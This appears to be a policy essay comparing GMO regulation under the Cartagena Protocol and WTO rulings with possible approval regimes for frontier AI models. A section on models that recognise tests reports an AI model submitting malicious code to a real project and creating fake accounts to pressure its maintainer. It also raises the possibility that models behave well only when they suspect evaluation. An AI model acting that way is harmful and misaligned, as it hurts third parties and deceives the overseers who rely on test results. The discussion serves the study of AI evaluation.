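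Money would solve only part of the problem, because parliaments must also be willing to pass the biosafety laws that technical staff draft. The Parties have a roster of experts whom an importing state can ask for help with a decision, and in 2022 they urged donors to pay for laws, risk assessment and laboratory detection, according to a decision published by CBD. The committee nonetheless saw only limited progress on legislation and called for more political will.

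### A ban with exceptions and a slow approval system

Suppose one country bans all genetically modified seed but lets its ministry grant exemptions. Its neighbour has no ban but requires approval before import. Each ministry receives applications for ten varieties, approves three and never answers the other seven. Farmers in both countries can then buy three varieties, or all ten if silence counts as consent.

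Whether imports may proceed when the government has not answered therefore matters more than whether the law is called a ban or an approval system. The European Union's de facto moratorium worked like the second country's system, because the EU had an approval law but granted no new approvals.

A ban and a slow approval system still differ politically. A parliament that votes for a ban has to defend it, and voters know whom to blame. When applications pile up in an approval system, each official can say that the file is still under review. It is also easier to deny to other countries that a slow system is a ban, although World Trade Organization law separately prohibits undue delay in approval procedures. For AI, a government that promised only "licensing" could impose a complete halt by understaffing the licensing office.

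### A frontier model on the Protocol's clock

Suppose an authority receives notice of a new frontier model on 2 March 2026, and the developer waits for consent before release. Under the Protocol's time limits, the authority has until 31 May to acknowledge the notice and until 27 November to decide. If it asks one question and the developer takes 60 days to answer, the decision deadline moves to 26 January 2027.

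By 27 November the model would probably have been out of date. Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 5.5 and the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 came roughly two months apart, which is less time than the Protocol allows just for acknowledging a notice. A nine-month wait could cost a frontier developer most of a model's commercial value, because the model may lead the field for only a few months. The developer of a good seed variety can absorb the same wait because the variety can sell for many years.

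Delaying release would also leave testing and internal use unrestricted, just as an exemption for contained work would. By the time the authority decided, the maker might already have built a newer product than the one under review.

A workable version would need shorter limits and several approvals, the first of them before training. The periods below are illustrative.

| Stage | What the developer submits | Time limit | If the authority does not answer |
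|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training plan, expected abilities, containment and monitoring | 30 days | Training does not start |
| At set points during training | Results of capability tests | 7 days | Training may continue to the next set point, then stops |
| Before use inside the company | Results from outside evaluators | 14 days | The company does not use the model, except for the evaluators' tests |
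| Before release | Full safety case | 30 days | No release |
| Minor update to an approved model | Notice and test results | None | The update goes ahead at once |

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a month could be enough for at least some questions, since the company settled its doubt about the Critical level in 25 days. But it was testing its own model with its own staff. Outside evaluators would need access well before the review period began, and a developer that supplied an incomplete file would have to face a delay, as an exporter does under the Protocol.

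The last row is based on Article 13, under which an importing state can announce in advance that certain shipments may take place at the same time as it is notified of them, or need no approval. This row would be the hardest to write. Approval for a modified seed can cover later shipments because the organism stays the same, but a developer can considerably change a model's abilities with more reinforcement learning and keep its name. The rule would have to define a minor update by test results and the amount of further training, and treat anything larger as a new model.

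A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so an authority approving training would judge the plan and the safeguards, with some help from results on earlier models. The table therefore includes further checks during training.

### Should silence mean refusal?

The best reason for treating silence as refusal is that applicants usually have far more staff and money than the authority. If silence meant consent, a company could send a very long file to an office with two scientists and wait for the deadline to pass. Under the Protocol's default, the applicant has to persuade the authority to approve the product, so a poor country does not have to hire staff just to keep it out. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because the authority can approve the product later but may be unable to recall a plant that has spread or a model whose weights people have copied.

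The objections are also strong. An authority can avoid giving reasons by never answering, and a government can halt a technology by cutting the authority's budget, without evidence of danger or a vote. Officials also have an incentive to wait, since the public will blame them for a harmful product they approved but seldom for a useful one they left undecided. With AI, the useful product might be a model that finds software flaws before attackers do. Developers facing endless delay might also move their training to a country that doesn't require approval.

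On balance, an authority's failure to respond should count as refusal for the training, internal use and release of a new frontier model, because some of the possible harm is irreversible. But the authority should face consequences for delay. If it misses a deadline, the halt could continue for another 14 days, within which it would have to publish either a decision or its reasons for needing more time. After that, the developer could take the case to an independent panel with the power to decide. Developers should pay for the reviews through fees, as exporters may have to under the Protocol. The panel would still need people who can evaluate a frontier model, and it would be competing with the authority and the developers to hire them.

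## Risk assessment and disputes over the evidence

Under the Cartagena Protocol, an authority deciding on a seed import must base its decision on a risk assessment, and Annex III describes how to carry one out. The risk assessment annex appears as Annex II in IISD's report on the January 2000 conference, but Annex II of the adopted Protocol lists the information governments must share about commodities such as grain.

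### The principles of Annex III

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annex III. Risk Assessment*, assessors work case by case. The information they need depends on the organism, its intended use and the environment it will probably enter. American approval of a maize variety therefore does not settle whether its risks are acceptable in Mexico, where the wild relatives of maize grow. The drawback is that a seed company may have to answer much the same questions in every country.

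Assessors also compare the modified organism with its unmodified parent. This keeps them from blaming a new gene in maize, for example, for harm to wildlife that ordinary maize would also cause. But the principle doesn't specify how farmers grow the parent crop. Maize modified to kill caterpillars compares well with maize sprayed with insecticide and less well with unsprayed maize, and an assessor could defend either comparison.

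Under another principle, a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus "should not necessarily be interpreted" as showing a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. Neither a company claiming that its seed is safe nor a campaigner claiming that it is dangerous can rely on missing evidence alone. This principle is compatible with Article 10.6, which lets a state refuse an import under uncertainty, as long as the assessment and the decision stay separate. The assessor reports that the extent of the harm is unknown, and the minister may refuse the seed for that reason without either of them having found it dangerous.

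### An insect-resistant maize, step by step

Bt maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars when they eat the plant. Farmers grow it to control the European corn borer, whose caterpillars tunnel through maize stalks. Annex III does not bind the United States, but one risk of this crop is a good worked example because researchers there and in Canada studied it so thoroughly.

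The first step in a risk assessment is to identify new characteristics that might cause harm. Bt maize pollen can contain the plant's insecticidal protein, and the wind carries pollen onto milkweed, the only food of monarch butterfly caterpillars. In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae* (1999), John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University dusted some milkweed leaves with Bt pollen and others with ordinary maize pollen, and left the rest bare. They put five caterpillars on each leaf and used five leaves for each treatment. After four days, 44 per cent of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen had died, while all those on the other leaves were alive.

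The second step is to estimate how likely the harm is, given how much of the toxin the animals will encounter. Losey's team had matched the dose by eye to leaves from maize fields, without counting the pollen grains. A group of American and Canadian scientists, funded by the US Department of Agriculture and the seed industry, then counted grains on leaves in and around maize fields and published its results together in 2001. John Pleasants and colleagues found an average of about 171 grains per square centimetre on milkweed inside the fields and about 14 on milkweed two metres outside. Many caterpillars also feed before or after the short period when maize sheds its pollen.

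The third step is to evaluate the consequences if the harm occurs. In tests lasting only a few days, pollen from the two main types of Bt maize had no acute effect on caterpillars at the densities found in fields. A third type, event 176, had much more toxin in its pollen and did harm them, but farmers grew it on less than 2 per cent of American maize land and it was already being phased out. Galen Dively and colleagues (2004) later exposed caterpillars to the pollen for as long as the maize shed it, and about 24 per cent fewer of them became adults.

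The fourth step combines likelihood and consequences into an overall risk. Dively and colleagues estimated that Bt pollen would kill an additional 0.6 per cent of monarch caterpillars. Together with the 24 per cent, this implies that about one caterpillar in forty was exposed:

0.025 × 0.24 ≈ 0.006

In the fifth step, the assessor advises whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. In this case, the assessor might recommend approving the crop without event 176, or requiring a border of ordinary maize around each field. The last step is to deal with any remaining uncertainty by asking for more information, taking precautions or monitoring the crop after release.

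This case supports the Annex III approach. A laboratory study pointed to a real hazard, field studies measured the exposure, and within about two years most of the scientists involved agreed that the risk was small. But monarchs still declined. Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser (2012) estimated that between 1999 and 2010 the amount of milkweed in the American Midwest fell by 58 per cent and the number of monarchs the region produced fell by 81 per cent. They mainly blamed weedkiller, which farmers could now spray over whole fields of crops modified to tolerate it. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline this explains. If Pleasants and Oberhauser are even half right, herbicide tolerance did far more damage than the pollen that researchers had been studying. The later steps of an Annex III assessment can only measure harms identified in the first step.

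### Modified genes in Mexico's native maize

Mexico, where farmers first domesticated maize, stopped allowing plantings of genetically modified maize in 1998. David Quist and Ignacio Chapela (2001), of the University of California, Berkeley, nonetheless reported modified DNA in native varieties from the mountains of Oaxaca. In *Transgenic DNA introgressed into traditional maize landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico*, published in *Nature*, they searched for a piece of viral DNA that genetic engineers often use to switch on an inserted gene. They found it in four of six samples from farmers' fields and in grain from a government food store, but not in maize from Peru or in Oaxacan seed stored since 1971.

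Quist and Chapela also made a bolder claim based on a second method, which seemed to show the foreign DNA at many places in the maize genome, as if it were breaking up and moving around. Two groups of critics replied in *Nature* in 2002 that this method easily produces false results and that several of the sequences looked like ordinary maize DNA. Quist and Chapela conceded some of the errors and offered new evidence that modified DNA was present. The editor wrote that the evidence did not justify publishing the original paper, but did not formally retract it.

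The critics had cast much less doubt on the simpler claim that modified genes had reached native maize. Sol Ortiz-García and colleagues (2005) tested this claim on a far larger scale and found no modified genes in more than 150,000 seeds collected from 125 Oaxacan fields in 2003 and 2004. Alma Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues (2009) then found modified genes in three of 23 places sampled in 2001, and again when they resampled two of the three in 2004.

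These results are compatible if the genes were rare and confined to a few villages, because even a large survey can miss a cluster. The most likely source is American grain that farmers bought as food and then planted, which importing countries had feared would happen when they negotiated the Protocol. Quist and Chapela were probably right that the genes were present and wrong about how they behaved, but in public people tended to accept or reject both claims together.

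### Séralini's rats

In *Long term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize* (2012), Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and colleagues described a two-year feeding study in rats, whereas most earlier feeding studies had lasted about ninety days. They divided 200 rats into twenty groups of ten, with one control group and nine treated groups for each sex. The treated rats ate modified maize at one of three doses, with or without Roundup sprayed on the crop, or drank water containing Roundup. The team reported more tumours and earlier deaths among treated females, and published photographs of rats with very large tumours.

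The groups were too small to support this conclusion. Two of the ten control females died early, compared with seven of ten in the treated group with the most early deaths. If the diets made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear in about 7 per cent of such comparisons, and the team had nine treated groups of females in which one could appear. This strain of rat often develops tumours in old age anyway. Deaths also did not rise steadily with the dose, although Séralini argued that some toxins do not follow that pattern.

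The European Food Safety Authority rejected the findings in November 2012. A year later the journal's editor, who had found no sign of fraud, retracted the paper as inconclusive. Séralini's supporters objected that journals publish many inconclusive studies and seldom retract them for that reason. They also pointed out that the journal had recently given an editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist. The retraction was a mistake for at least the first of these reasons, since it gave Séralini a grievance that a published rebuttal would not have. Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in 2014 without a new scientific review. By then Kenya had banned GMO imports, partly because of the study, and it kept the ban after the retraction.

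The European Union paid for a better test of the same maize. Its two-year cancer study used fifty rats of each sex per group. Pablo Steinberg and colleagues (2019) reported no adverse effects. Séralini had a reasonable case for longer studies, but it took seven years to find out reliably whether his alarm was justified.

### The 2016 review and the scientists who denied a consensus

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (US National Academies, 2016) reviewed more than 900 publications. It found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. But it called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem and found little sign that the crops had made American yields grow faster overall.

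Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues (2015) argued in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to support general claims of safety. About 300 people signed an earlier version in 2013. Hilbeck and colleagues did not claim that modified food was harmful, and they wanted each product assessed separately. The Academies' committee also warned against sweeping statements about modified crops, so the two documents conflict less than their reputations suggest.

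The committee and Hilbeck and colleagues mainly disagree about how strongly twenty years without detected harm supports the safety of genetically modified food. That depends on how likely researchers were to notice any harm. The committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little, and found no difference that suggested the food was a cause. This comparison would probably reveal a large effect or a rare new disease, but it could easily miss a small increase in a common cancer. The committee therefore has the better argument about large effects, though Hilbeck and colleagues still have a point about small ones.

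### Facts and acceptable risk

Some disputes about GMOs would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. In 2004 the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a body set up by Canada, Mexico and the United States, published *Maize and Biodiversity*, a report on the Oaxacan case. The commission's advisers saw no reason to expect a modified gene to affect the diversity of native maize more than genes from other modern varieties. They also reported that many of the region's farmers considered any modified genes in their maize an unacceptable risk to their way of farming. Another genetic survey couldn't show that these farmers were wrong to object, because it would only measure how far the genes had spread.

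A useful test is to ask each side which result would change its mind. Someone who opposed Bt maize to protect monarch butterflies should have become somewhat less opposed after 2001, but someone who objects to corporate control of seed had no reason to. The second person might still have cited Losey because regulators will listen to an argument about butterflies. Supporters of a crop can likewise present a commercial interest as a demand for sound science.

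The fifth step of Annex III makes this confusion more likely because it has the assessor recommend whether the risks are acceptable. Toxicology cannot be used to determine how many caterpillars a country should be willing to lose for a larger harvest. It would be better for assessors to report the expected harm and the options for reducing it, and for an elected government to decide what is acceptable and give its reasons.

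### Eight years of work on guidance

Annex III is short, and countries with little experience wanted more practical instructions. In 2008 the Parties set up an expert group and an online forum to write them, although an earlier group had advised in 2005 that general guidance was not a priority. Hokanson (2019), who was an observer on the expert group from 2012 to 2016, describes what went wrong in *When Policy Meets Practice*. The group mainly produced the Roadmap, a general guide to risk assessment, but also wrote chapters on particular organisms such as mosquitoes and trees.

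Governments nominated the full members, and the secretariat chose among them, taking regional balance into account. Of the 26 countries in the Protocol that had approved a modified crop for cultivation, 14 had nobody in the group. Scientists from the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina had far more experience, but they could attend only as observers. The full members sometimes barred them from even listening to discussions of the group's recommendations.

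Forty-three Parties then tested the Roadmap, rating it from 1 to 5 on whether it was practical, useful, consistent with the Protocol and based on experience. Parties that assessed crops for commercial growing gave it an average of 3.6, and the rest gave it an average of 4.1. Niger and Yemen, which had never assessed a living modified organism, gave it full marks, while Brazil and Japan gave it 2. Third World Network, an advocacy group that also gave it full marks, saw overwhelming support in the results, particularly from developing countries, but Hokanson concludes that assessors with experience liked it least.

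Hokanson is probably right that experience mattered, but politics may have mattered as much. Among the experienced Parties in Hokanson's data, the European ones gave the Roadmap an average score of about 4.0 and the others about 3.2. Norway, which gave it full marks, grows no modified crops commercially, while Brazil exports them on a huge scale. The participating organisations split in a similar way, with an industry coalition giving the Roadmap 1.75.

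In February 2016, experienced assessors from twelve jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil and India, compared the Roadmap with assessments from their own work. Most already considered nearly half of its concepts, and most ignored only about a tenth. They still judged it impractical because its structure did not match how an assessment proceeds and its treatment of uncertainty went beyond Annex III.

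The Parties met in Cancún, Mexico, that December. The expert group's full members had unanimously recommended endorsing the guidance, but the Parties agreed only to "take note of" it. Some complained that they had not had time to study the final version, for which a subgroup of five had handled more than 775 comments. Others feared that endorsing a voluntary text would make it compulsory in practice. Third World Network has since argued that no Party should deny voluntary guidance to others that want it. That argument would be fair if the text stayed voluntary in practice, but an importing government could have cited an endorsed Roadmap to justify demanding more data from an exporter.

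### Guidance on gene drives

In 2018 the Parties agreed on a procedure for choosing topics for further guidance, and in 2022 they chose gene drives. Gene drives are a better subject than an ordinary crop because existing methods fit them badly. Third World Network points out that nobody can recall a gene drive after its release and that it would very likely cross a border, where the Protocol's consent procedure might not work.

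The Parties adopted their decision on risk assessment, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *CP-11/7. Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), in Cali, Colombia, on 30 October 2024. The new gene drive guidance had taken two years, compared with eight for the Roadmap. In the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024), supporters of the research call the guidance's adoption a turning point. They probably expect a recognised method to make approvals easier to obtain, while critics wanted a method that would expose the dangers, so both sides had a reason to want guidance.

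The argument over further guidance continued. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), a review by employees of the seed and chemicals company BASF, objects that the focus under the Convention is almost exclusively on precaution. Governments disagreed about risk assessment again at the preparatory meeting in October 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), a draft decision from that meeting, proposed voluntary guidance on modified fish and microorganisms, a new expert group, and a technical note on turning broad protection goals into things an assessor can measure. Such a note would have helped in the monarch dispute, where "protecting biodiversity" could have meant the survival of caterpillars exposed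 to maize pollen or the amount of milkweed in Iowa.

Under the draft, the secretariat would keep collecting information on countries' experience with the gene drive guidance. The secretariat asked for submissions in April 2026, six months before the Parties adopted their decision at Yerevan.

### No unmodified model to compare with

A plant breeder can grow modified maize next to its parent, but a frontier AI model has no equivalent parent because its predecessor usually differs in size, data and training methods all at once. Evaluators have to choose another comparison, and all the options are incomplete.

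| Comparison | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | The added risk of one release | Small increases that add up over several releases |
| A person using the ordinary internet | How much the model helps a human attacker | Harm that an AI agent does on its own |
| The same model without safeguards | How much the safeguards reduce the danger | Ways around the safeguards that testers did not try |

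Comparing each model with the one before it is the most tempting choice of baseline and the most dangerous, because a regulator could approve a very dangerous model through a series of small increases in risk. Assessors of genetically modified plants mostly avoid this problem because they usually compare each new plant with an unmodified one.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

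Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean AI more than doubled the chance of success.

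The trial is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn almost any novice into a capable virologist, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, because whether a difference is statistically significant depends partly on how many people took part. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Under Annex III's rule on ignorance, the lack of evidence on these newer models shows neither that they are safe nor that they are dangerous.

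### Models that recognise a test

Unlike maize in a field trial, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This possibility weakens test results, the evidence that developers and governments rely on most.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replaying the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about right and wrong were a poor guide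 to its behaviour.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may have held back because they suspected a test. The attack rate alone does not show which is true, and only the first would be reassuring about their behavior in ordinary use.

Researchers can partly separate them by intervening inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's staff suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may change other things. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, but the most realistic test is connected to the real internet, and the July incident shows why that is dangerous.

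Tests of this kind provide stronger evidence of danger than of safety. An attack during a test shows that the model can attack and sometimes will. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests. A rule that lifts a pause after a clean set of results would rely on this weaker evidence.

### How experts disagree about AI

Part of the disagreement about AI is over how fast it is improving, which events can settle. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised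 revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September. A government that waits for experts to agree that a capability is close will therefore probably act late. However, the record covers only eighteen months, and the same forecasters could start to overestimate progress.

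In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Unlike the more alarmed researchers, they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones.

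Todd's benchmark results do little to refute them, because they expect fast progress on exactly the kind of tasks in a mathematics benchmark. The revenue figures count against them somewhat more, since customers have to adopt a product before they pay for it. But revenue does not measure how much a company's work has changed. The best evidence would come from open-ended work, where the two sides could agree in advance on what result would count, much as the monarch researchers agreed on what to measure.

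The argument is strongest for harms that need slow social change, such as the loss of jobs across an industry. It is weaker for cyberattacks, such as the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because they can happen without the target first reorganising itself around AI.

Other disagreements are about which risks to accept. Two people could both put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and still disagree about a pause, because one hopes that AI will cure a child's disease within five years and the other would accept almost any delay to avoid that risk. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and strengthening it could appeal to both.

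### What scientific panels can settle

Two international bodies now review the evidence on AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, but they do not recommend policies. The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. They are to summarise existing research once a year, also without prescribing policy.

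Panels like these can establish which findings other teams have reproduced and which rest on a single study. They can also separate a study's sound claims from its weak ones, which might have limited the damage that Quist and Chapela's bolder result did to their simpler one. Their conclusions will not end political disagreement. The National Academies' review was far more thorough than any single feeding study, but it did not lead most European governments to approve modified crops for cultivation, and some of their voters had objections unrelated to toxicity.

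The Protocol's expert group tried to reconcile its members' views in one guidance text, and few practitioners were satisfied with the result. Hokanson suggests that a group could record its differences instead. An AI panel might report that its members agree on what the July test found but disagree on why the newer models attacked less often, and give the reasons for each view. That would be more useful to a minister than a vague statement that every member had signed.

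Annual reports are also slow, so each will describe the previous generation of models. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions, which helps, but the updates still depend on research that others have already done. The monarch dispute ended quickly because critics, regulators and companies went into the fields together and counted pollen. Neither AI panel can order an equivalent study. Independent researchers would need many more replays of the newer Claude models, and access to their internal workings, to learn whether the models are better behaved or only better at spotting a test, and for that they depend on Anthropic's consent.

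## Trade law and the European GMO moratorium

A government that halts imports while the evidence is unsettled may have to defend the halt before a trade tribunal. The European Union had to defend a GMO moratorium it had never formally adopted, and Mexico its limits on genetically modified maize. Both lost, largely because of how they had made their decisions or avoided making them.

### How Europe stopped approvals without deciding to

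*Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) describes the EU's approval procedure for genetically modified products in the 1990s. A company applied to the member state where it planned to sell its product first, and scientists there assessed the risks. If another member state or the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected and the parties could not resolve the objection, an EU scientific committee made a second assessment. The Commission then drafted a decision, which needed a large majority of the member states' weighted votes, first in a committee and then in the Council of ministers. If the Council failed to decide within three months, the Commission could approve the product itself. Finally, the member state that had received the application gave its written consent. The law set no time limit for the whole procedure.

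The last GMO approval before the moratorium came in October 1998. In June 1999, EU environment ministers agreed to revise the main law on releasing GMOs, but Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought the revision too weak. They declared that they would take steps to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling GMO products and tracing them through the food chain.

These five states held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, more than the 26 needed to block a majority. But they could not reject a product alone, because the Commission could approve it once the Council missed its deadline. The moratorium therefore lasted only as long as the Commission chose not to overrule them.

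Applications stalled at every stage, although no law banned GMOs. Member states repeatedly asked companies for more information, and the companies had to update their files when the revised law took effect in October 2002. Some products passed every assessment and vote, but the national authority then withheld its final consent. The Union adopted its labelling and traceability rules in 2003 and began approving products again in 2004.

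### What counted as undue delay

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the Union to the WTO in May 2003. They challenged the general moratorium, the delays to 27 particular products, and nine safeguard measures, which are bans by individual member states on products the Union has already approved. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*.

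The European Union denied that any moratorium existed and said that each delay had its own reason. The United States replied that the EU had let some products advance but had let none reach a final decision (USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Second Substantive Meeting*, 2005). In its September 2006 report, the panel found that a general de facto moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel (WTO, 2006).

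The panel next had to decide whether the moratorium was itself a health or plant-protection measure under the SPS Agreement. If it was, the Union needed a risk assessment to support it, and no assessment had found all GMOs dangerous as a group. The panel held that the moratorium was only a procedural decision to postpone final answers, so the complaints that it lacked scientific support failed. But the SPS Agreement also requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", and the Union had breached that duty for 24 of the 27 products.

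Oliva and Zarrilli (2007) explain in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* that the panel judged whether a delay was undue more by its reason than its length. A government may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product meets its requirements. One application for a modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, and the panel still considered the evidence of undue delay too weak.

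The panel considered two possible justifications for the general moratorium and rejected both:

- The existing law was inadequate. The panel answered that rules the Union had not yet adopted were not yet its requirements. If officials thought labelling essential, they could have approved products on condition that companies labelled them.
- The science was still developing and called for caution. The panel accepted some caution but held that without limits it would "swallow the discipline", meaning that the duty to decide would disappear. Where evidence is thin, a government can still refuse, approve with conditions or impose a provisional ban.

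The second answer is persuasive, because a refusal has to come with reasons that an exporter can contest. The first is less convincing, because although a company can label its own seed, tracing a cargo of maize requires every miller and trader who handles it to keep records, and a condition in one company's approval would not bind them all.

Sungjoon Cho, a trade lawyer, criticises the ruling on different grounds in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law. The panel treated the Union's approval law as an SPS measure. Cho argues that it could have treated the moratorium the same way, as an application of that law, but would then have had to examine the science. Governments could draw an awkward lesson from this, because the Union avoided having to justify a general ban scientifically by never deciding, and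 lost only on delay.

### Why the national bans failed

The safeguard measures were formal bans, so they had to rest on a risk assessment. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had adopted them under a clause of EU law that allowed a member state to act on new information. The Union's scientific committees reviewed each ban and found it unjustified, but the Commission never took the six governments to court and then had to defend the bans at the WTO.

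Austria banned MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, citing new studies suggesting that it might harm insects other than pests and that pests might become resistant to its toxin. The panel objected that Austria had not evaluated how likely either harm was, which the Protocol's Annex III treats as a separate step from identifying a hazard. A ban on Bt maize based only on John Losey's monarch experiment would also have lacked an estimate of likelihood.

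The Union argued that governments may follow a minority view among scientists. The panel accepted this only where the minority view formed part of the risk assessment, but the Union's own assessments were favourable to the products.

That left Article 5.7, which permits provisional bans on four conditions, the first being that the evidence is insufficient. The Union argued that evidence could be sufficient for the EU but insufficient for a more cautious member state such as Austria. The panel disagreed, reasoning that a valid assessment remained valid even if one government found it too imprecise. Because such an assessment existed, the evidence was sufficient and Article 5.7 did not apply.

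Oliva and Zarrilli worry that, under this reasoning, if one WTO member's assessment proves that the evidence is sufficient, an American study of maize might prevent Mexico from adopting a provisional ban, even though the risks there are different. The ruling does not have to mean this, because the Union's assessments covered the territory of the states with the bans. A tribunal could reasonably ask whether a foreign assessment covers the importing country's environment.

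### Why the panel did not apply the Protocol

The Union also relied on the Cartagena Protocol. The Vienna Convention, which sets rules for interpreting treaties, requires a tribunal to take account of other international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean all members of the WTO. The Protocol had 135 Parties by then, but none of the three complainants had joined, so the panel was not obliged to consider it. The panel left open what should happen when every country in a dispute has joined the other treaty.

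The panel could still have chosen to consult the Protocol, as it might a dictionary, to clarify the meaning of trade terms. In its report, *European Communities* (WTO, 2006), the panel wrote that it did not find this "necessary or appropriate", and gave almost no explanation. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law, because the question was unsettled and it thought it could resolve the case without an answer.

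Oliva and Zarrilli find the reasoning on precaution weak, since the panel had accepted that the principle would be relevant if it were such a rule. They also point out that hardly any environmental treaty includes every WTO member. On the panel's reading, WTO panels would almost never have to take such treaties into account. African governments that had based their import rules on the Protocol could find it of little help in a trade dispute.

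The panel's best argument was that the United States had not consented to the Protocol, and it is hard to see why a treaty it stayed out of should reduce its rights under one it joined. But the panel could have taken the Protocol into account without applying it. It could have treated the Protocol's 270-day decision period, and its allowance for further questions, as evidence of what many governments consider a reasonable time. The Union would probably still have lost, because officials who had decided to approve nothing were not using the extra time to reach a decision.

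The three complainants had not asked for a ruling on the approval law itself. According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, the panel did not decide whether modified products were safe, whether they were "like" conventional ones, or whether Europe could require approval before sale. It also did not review the system of product-by-product assessment or the scientific committees' conclusions. The ruling therefore did not support campaigners' claims that it was a defeat for European caution or companies' claims that it proved the products safe.

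### When is evidence insufficient?

In *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, Elisa Vecchione argues that WTO procedure paradoxically makes a defending government prove, with evidence, that the evidence is inadequate. The 2006 panel formally placed the burden of proof on the complainants because it treated Article 5.7 as a right, but in practice a government has to point to a gap in the evidence, and the more research it cites, the better informed it appears.

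A dispute over hormone-treated beef eased the problem. Europe lost the original case in 1998 but kept its ban, and the United States and Canada imposed punitive tariffs in response. In 2003 the European Union replaced part of the ban with provisional bans on five hormones and argued that the tariffs should end. A WTO panel ruled that because international experts had already assessed the hormones, Europe needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that called the basic science into question to justify the provisional bans.

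The WTO's Appellate Body overturned that part of the ruling in October 2008, in *Hormones Suspension*. It held that new evidence can make earlier evidence insufficient without overturning a whole field. An existing international assessment does not settle whether the evidence is sufficient, because a government that wants more protection than the international standard provides may need to know more. But scientific controversy alone is not enough, and the gap in the evidence must prevent an adequate assessment of the risk. *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* (Mercurio and Shao, 2010) examines this change in the rulings on Article 5.7.

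The Appellate Body could not determine from the record whether the five bans were lawful, so Europe won only on which legal test applied. Austria would have had a better chance of defending its ban on MON 810 under that test. It could have argued that the new insect studies undermined the Union's assessment, but it would still have had to explain why scientists could no longer estimate the risk, and then look for the missing information.

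### What Europe changed and what it kept

The Commission called the panel's 2006 ruling obsolete, and the Union did not appeal. According to CORDIS, the Union had by then decided on ten products and was reviewing more than thirty others. The panel's recommendation on the general moratorium applied only "if, and to the extent that" the moratorium still existed. Cho questions whether three years of litigation over a procedural point was fruitful.

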